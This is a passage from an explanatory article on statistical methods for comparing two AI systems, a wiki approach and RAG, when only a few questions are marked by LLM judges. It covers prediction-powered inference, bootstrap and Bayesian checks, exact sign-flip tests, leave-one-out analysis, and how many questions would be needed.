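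$$\hat\mu=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unmarked}}\tilde d_i+\frac1m\sum_{\text{marked}}\left(d_j-\lambda\tilde d_j\right).$$

The estimate is the mean of the human differences when $\lambda=0$, and the judge's mean on the unmarked questions plus the average human correction when $\lambda=1$. It is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased, and a well-chosen $\lambda$ reduces its variance.

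In one of Arawjo's synthetic examples, a judge that favours long answers compares two versions of a feedback tool on 60 items, with scores out of 25. The more concise version is truly better by 1.5 points, but the judge scores it 0.08 points lower. After correction with human marks on 15 items per version, the estimated difference is +1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

The correction is only as precise as the human sample allows. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance with two terms, one that falls as the judge marks more items and another that falls only as people mark more. Arawjo uses a formula for the number of human marks that would be equally informative without a judge:

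$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1-\rho^2\left(1-m/N\right)},$$

where $N$ is the total number of items and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and human ones. With 30 human marks, 300 items and $\rho^2=0.4$, the result is about 47.

Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human marks per condition, and Arawjo recommends 30. The human-marked items must also be a random selection that the evaluator has not used to tune the judge. Most versions of PPI assume that earlier results don't affect which items are selected, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this assumption for rankings built from pairwise comparisons.

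PPI does not help with three or four questions. Four questions produce only eight answers, so people could mark them all. Then $m=N$, the formula gives no gain, and the evaluator can use the human marks directly. Cochran had no human marks for the rubric criteria, so nobody knows how closely either judge's structure or mapping marks match what people would give.

### Why agreement between the checks is weak evidence

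The bootstrap and the Bayesian model both favour whichever system has the higher mean score in the sample. The resampled means centre on the sample mean difference. In the Bayesian model, for any value of $\sigma$, the posterior for $\mu$ centres on that difference multiplied by a positive fraction. So if the sample mean difference is above zero, the posterior mean is too, and the probability that $\mu$ is positive is above one half.

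The checks still disagree about the strength of the evidence for two of the six results. On the primary judge's groundedness marks, the bootstrap interval from 1 to 3 excludes zero, but the posterior probability of 0.937 is below the 0.95 threshold. Resampled means stay within the observed range, but the Bayesian model allows for a larger spread, which leaves about 6% of the posterior below zero.

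On the primary judge's mapping marks, the interval starts at 3.5, well above the threshold of +2, but the posterior probability is 0.938. The two checks disagree here mainly because the prior on $\mu$ pulls a large sample mean towards zero. In both cases, the disagreement is useful because it shows which assumption the verdict depends on.

Agreement between the two checks would be more persuasive if they could go wrong independently. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen discuss the philosopher William Wimsatt's view that robustness requires methods to be at least partly independent, and his warning that people who presume independence too readily can end up with "illusory robustness". *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that agreement can raise confidence somewhat without independence, but that high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent.

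Cochran's checks use the same marks for the same questions, and both treat the differences as independent draws. They differ in how they describe the population of differences, and only the Bayesian model uses a prior. When both support the averaged mapping result, that result doesn't depend entirely on the normal distribution or the prior. This is a real but small gain, and neither check tests the questions, the judges or the single wiki compilation.

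Adding more methods of the same kind would not help much. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four tests to each of seven close comparisons between models. The tests agreed on six comparisons and split on the seventh, where one gave p = 0.049 and another p = 0.054.

Collecting new data can reveal much more. After the main study, Cochran tried a version of RAG that breaks each question into two to five smaller ones and searches for each separately. Against this version, on the averaged marks, the wiki's lead on mapping, the only result that the Bayesian model had strongly corroborated, fell from 6.625 points to 0.375, and its lead of 1.625 on structure became a deficit of 0.25. This analysis was exploratory, and the new system also wrote longer answers than the original RAG, which may have raised its marks.

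### The exact sign-flip test

An evaluator can avoid both resampling and priors by using an exact sign-flip test. If two systems were interchangeable on every question, each difference would be just as likely to have the opposite sign. The test lists all $2^n$ combinations of signs and counts how many give a mean at least as high as the observed one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does this exactly for up to 12 questions.

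Groundedness differences of +1, +3 and +2 have eight possible combinations of signs, and only the original one has a mean of 2 or more. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/8, or 0.125. This is the smallest possible with three questions, so differences of +9, +9 and +9 would give the same result. With four questions the smallest is 1/16. A one-sided test needs five questions to get below 5%, and a two-sided test needs six.

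To test against a threshold of +2, the evaluator first subtracts 2 from each difference. The table compares this test with Cochran's two checks.

| Criterion | Marks used | Threshold | Bootstrap interval | Posterior probability of reaching threshold | One-sided sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Primary judge | +2 | 1.00 to 3.25 | 0.440 | 0.625 |
| Structure | Judge average | +2 | 0.75 to 2.88 | 0.283 | 0.813 |
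| Cross-paper mapping | Primary judge | +2 | 3.50 to 8.50 | 0.938 | 0.125 |
| Cross-paper mapping | Judge average | +2 | 4.13 to 8.50 | 0.967 | 0.063 |
| Groundedness | Primary judge | 0 | 1.00 to 3.00 | 0.937 | 0.125 |
| Groundedness | Judge average | 0 | −1.50 to 2.00 | 0.660 | 0.375 |

The posterior probabilities and the sign-flip p-values rank the results in the same order, apart from one tie. This agreement is expected because both depend on how far the same differences lie from the threshold.

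A t test gives much smaller p-values, 0.037 for groundedness on the primary judge's marks and 0.018 for averaged mapping. They are smaller because the test assumes that the differences are normally distributed. If the true mean were zero, three normal differences would rarely fall so close together and so far from zero.

That reasoning fails if the differences fall into two clusters. Suppose that on each factual question one system finds the right passage and the other misses it, so the difference is always close to either +2 or −2. If the two outcomes are equally likely, all three differences will be close to +2 one time in eight, and the t test will then give a small p-value even though the systems are equally good on average. Three questions are too few to tell whether the population of differences has this shape. The sign-flip test allows for the possibility, so it cannot give a p-value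 below 1/8.

The sign-flip test assumes that differences are symmetric around the value under test. This holds at zero if the systems are interchangeable. It is less likely to hold at +2, especially for mapping, where the top of the scale limits how far the wiki can lead.

Small samples can also make a decision rule impossible to satisfy. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) trained pairs of image and text classifiers with three random seeds, and allowed a claim of improvement only if a bootstrap interval was above zero and a two-sided sign-flip test gave p < 0.05. For one text classifier, the interval ran from 0.76 to 1.20 percentage points, but the sign-flip p-value was 0.24. An unpaired t test gave p = 0.003.

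The rule could not have declared an improvement with three seeds, because the smallest exact two-sided p-value is then 0.25 (the reported 0.24 reflects random sampling of signs). Du presents the rule as a cautious safeguard because it never declared an improvement in that setting. Du also expects it to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but it would need at least six.

If questions come in related groups, the evaluator has to flip all the signs within a group together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that set up software environments, does this for 14 families of tasks. For one pair of models, 24 of the 16,384 sign combinations were at least as extreme as the observed result, which gives p = 0.0015. Treating Cochran's two types of synthesis question as groups would leave only four combinations, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value would rise to 1/4.

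*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests a modest role for the test when few combinations are possible. The paper sets a minimum effect size in advance, bases its findings on that minimum, and uses the p-value only as corroboration. Cochran's plan gives the bootstrap and the Bayesian model a similar role alongside the thresholds for the mean.

### Leaving out one question or adding one

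On the averaged marks, the mean for mapping stays between +5.83 and +7.83 whichever question we omit, far above the threshold of +2. The mean for structure ranges from +1.0 to +2.0, and at the upper end the verdict changes from "weakly supported" to "supported". For groundedness, the three possible means are 0, +0.25 and +1.75, so omitting one of the questions removes RAG's lead.

Cochran thinks this spread accurately summarizes what four questions can support. It is easy to understand, needs no prior, and correctly separates the secure mapping result from the fragile structure result.

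But the range is not a confidence interval. Leaving out question $i$ moves the mean by $(\bar d-d_i)/(n-1)$, so its width is the gap between the highest and lowest differences divided by $n-1$. For structure, the range is 1.0 wide and the t interval is 4.2 wide. The leave-one-out means also contain the same information about spread as the standard error, because adding up their squared distances from the full mean and multiplying by $(n-1)/n$ gives $s^2/n$, the squared standard error.

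One more question could not bring the wiki's mean lead on mapping below the threshold. The four averaged mapping differences add up to 26.5, so even if the wiki lost a fifth question by 9 points, the largest possible margin, its mean lead would be 3.5. Two such losses would bring it below the threshold. The structure differences add up to 6.5, so a fifth question would have to favour the wiki by at least 3.5 points to bring the mean up to +2. For groundedness, a fourth question on which the wiki won by more than 2 points would refute the prediction.

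These calculations are exact and need no assumptions about a population, but they do not measure how likely such a question is. They also treat the judges' marks and the choice of opponent as given. Omitting questions did not reveal that a different RAG system would nearly eliminate the gap on mapping.

### How many questions would settle the structure result

The averaged structure difference is +1.625, which is 0.375 below the threshold, and the standard deviation of the differences is 1.315. If both the mean and the standard deviation stayed the same, a 95% interval would exclude +2.0 once 1.96 standard errors were smaller than 0.375. By the normal approximation, this requires

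$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times1.315}{0.375}\right)^2\approx47$$

questions.

Even 47 questions is an optimistic estimate. If the true difference were exactly 1.625, the sample mean would vary around it, and an interval from 47 questions would exclude +2.0 only about half the time. To exclude it 80% of the time, we replace 1.96 with 2.80, which raises the number of questions to about 97. Four questions also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation $\sigma$. Across its 95% confidence interval, the figure of 47 could be anything from about 15 to 650.

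It would be much easier to show that the wiki leads at all on structure. With the same mean and standard deviation, six questions would be enough for a t interval to exclude zero. For groundedness on the averaged marks, the normal approximation gives about 31 questions. Small sets are a common limitation. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, reports that its statistical tests have little power on a competition with 10 problems.

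An evaluator would do better to examine the disagreement between the judges before writing 47 synthesis questions. On structure, the primary judge's mean difference was 2.00 and the second judge's was 1.25. That gap of 0.75 is twice the 0.375 that the extra questions are meant to resolve. If that gap persisted, a larger sample would make the average of the two judges' scores more precise but would not reconcile their conflicting standards.

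### Three ways to report a comparison this small

One option is to report no statistics, as Arawjo's software does for fewer than 15 items. *Know when your numbers are significant*, a commentary for experimental biologists, advises researchers with two or three observations to plot them and leave out p-values and error bars. An interval or p-value can make a result look more settled than it is. With three questions, the bootstrap interval covers the true mean at most 75% of the time when differences vary continuously. But people still have to choose between systems, and without a measure of uncertainty they may rely on the mean alone.

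Others would fit a model and state its priors, arguing that outside knowledge matters most when samples are small. Packages such as HiBayES are designed for evaluations with little data. Arawjo, who chose mostly frequentist methods, accepts that Bayesian methods can be more principled in small studies and that posterior probabilities are closer to what readers want to know. But Arawjo also cautions that priors can be hard for users to specify, that some Bayesian intervals were too wide in the simulations, and that many methods need more computation. Another problem is that several verdicts on Cochran's data change with the prior.

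The remaining option is to publish every mark and let readers draw their own conclusions. Cochran does this, so others can recalculate the checks, swap the priors or look at each judge separately. Raw numbers can also mislead. Chance alone can easily produce three differences in the same direction, so +1, +3 and +2 are weaker evidence than they look. Readers also need to know how the evaluator chose the questions and what each judge saw.

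Evaluators can publish the marks whichever of the other two positions they take, and with three or four questions the marks fill only a line or two per criterion. At n = 3, publishing them makes the bootstrap interval redundant, because the interval runs from the lowest difference to the highest. A Bayesian model can add the probability that the true difference reaches a given threshold. This probability is worth reporting if a decision depends on the threshold and the evaluator shows the result under several reasonable priors.
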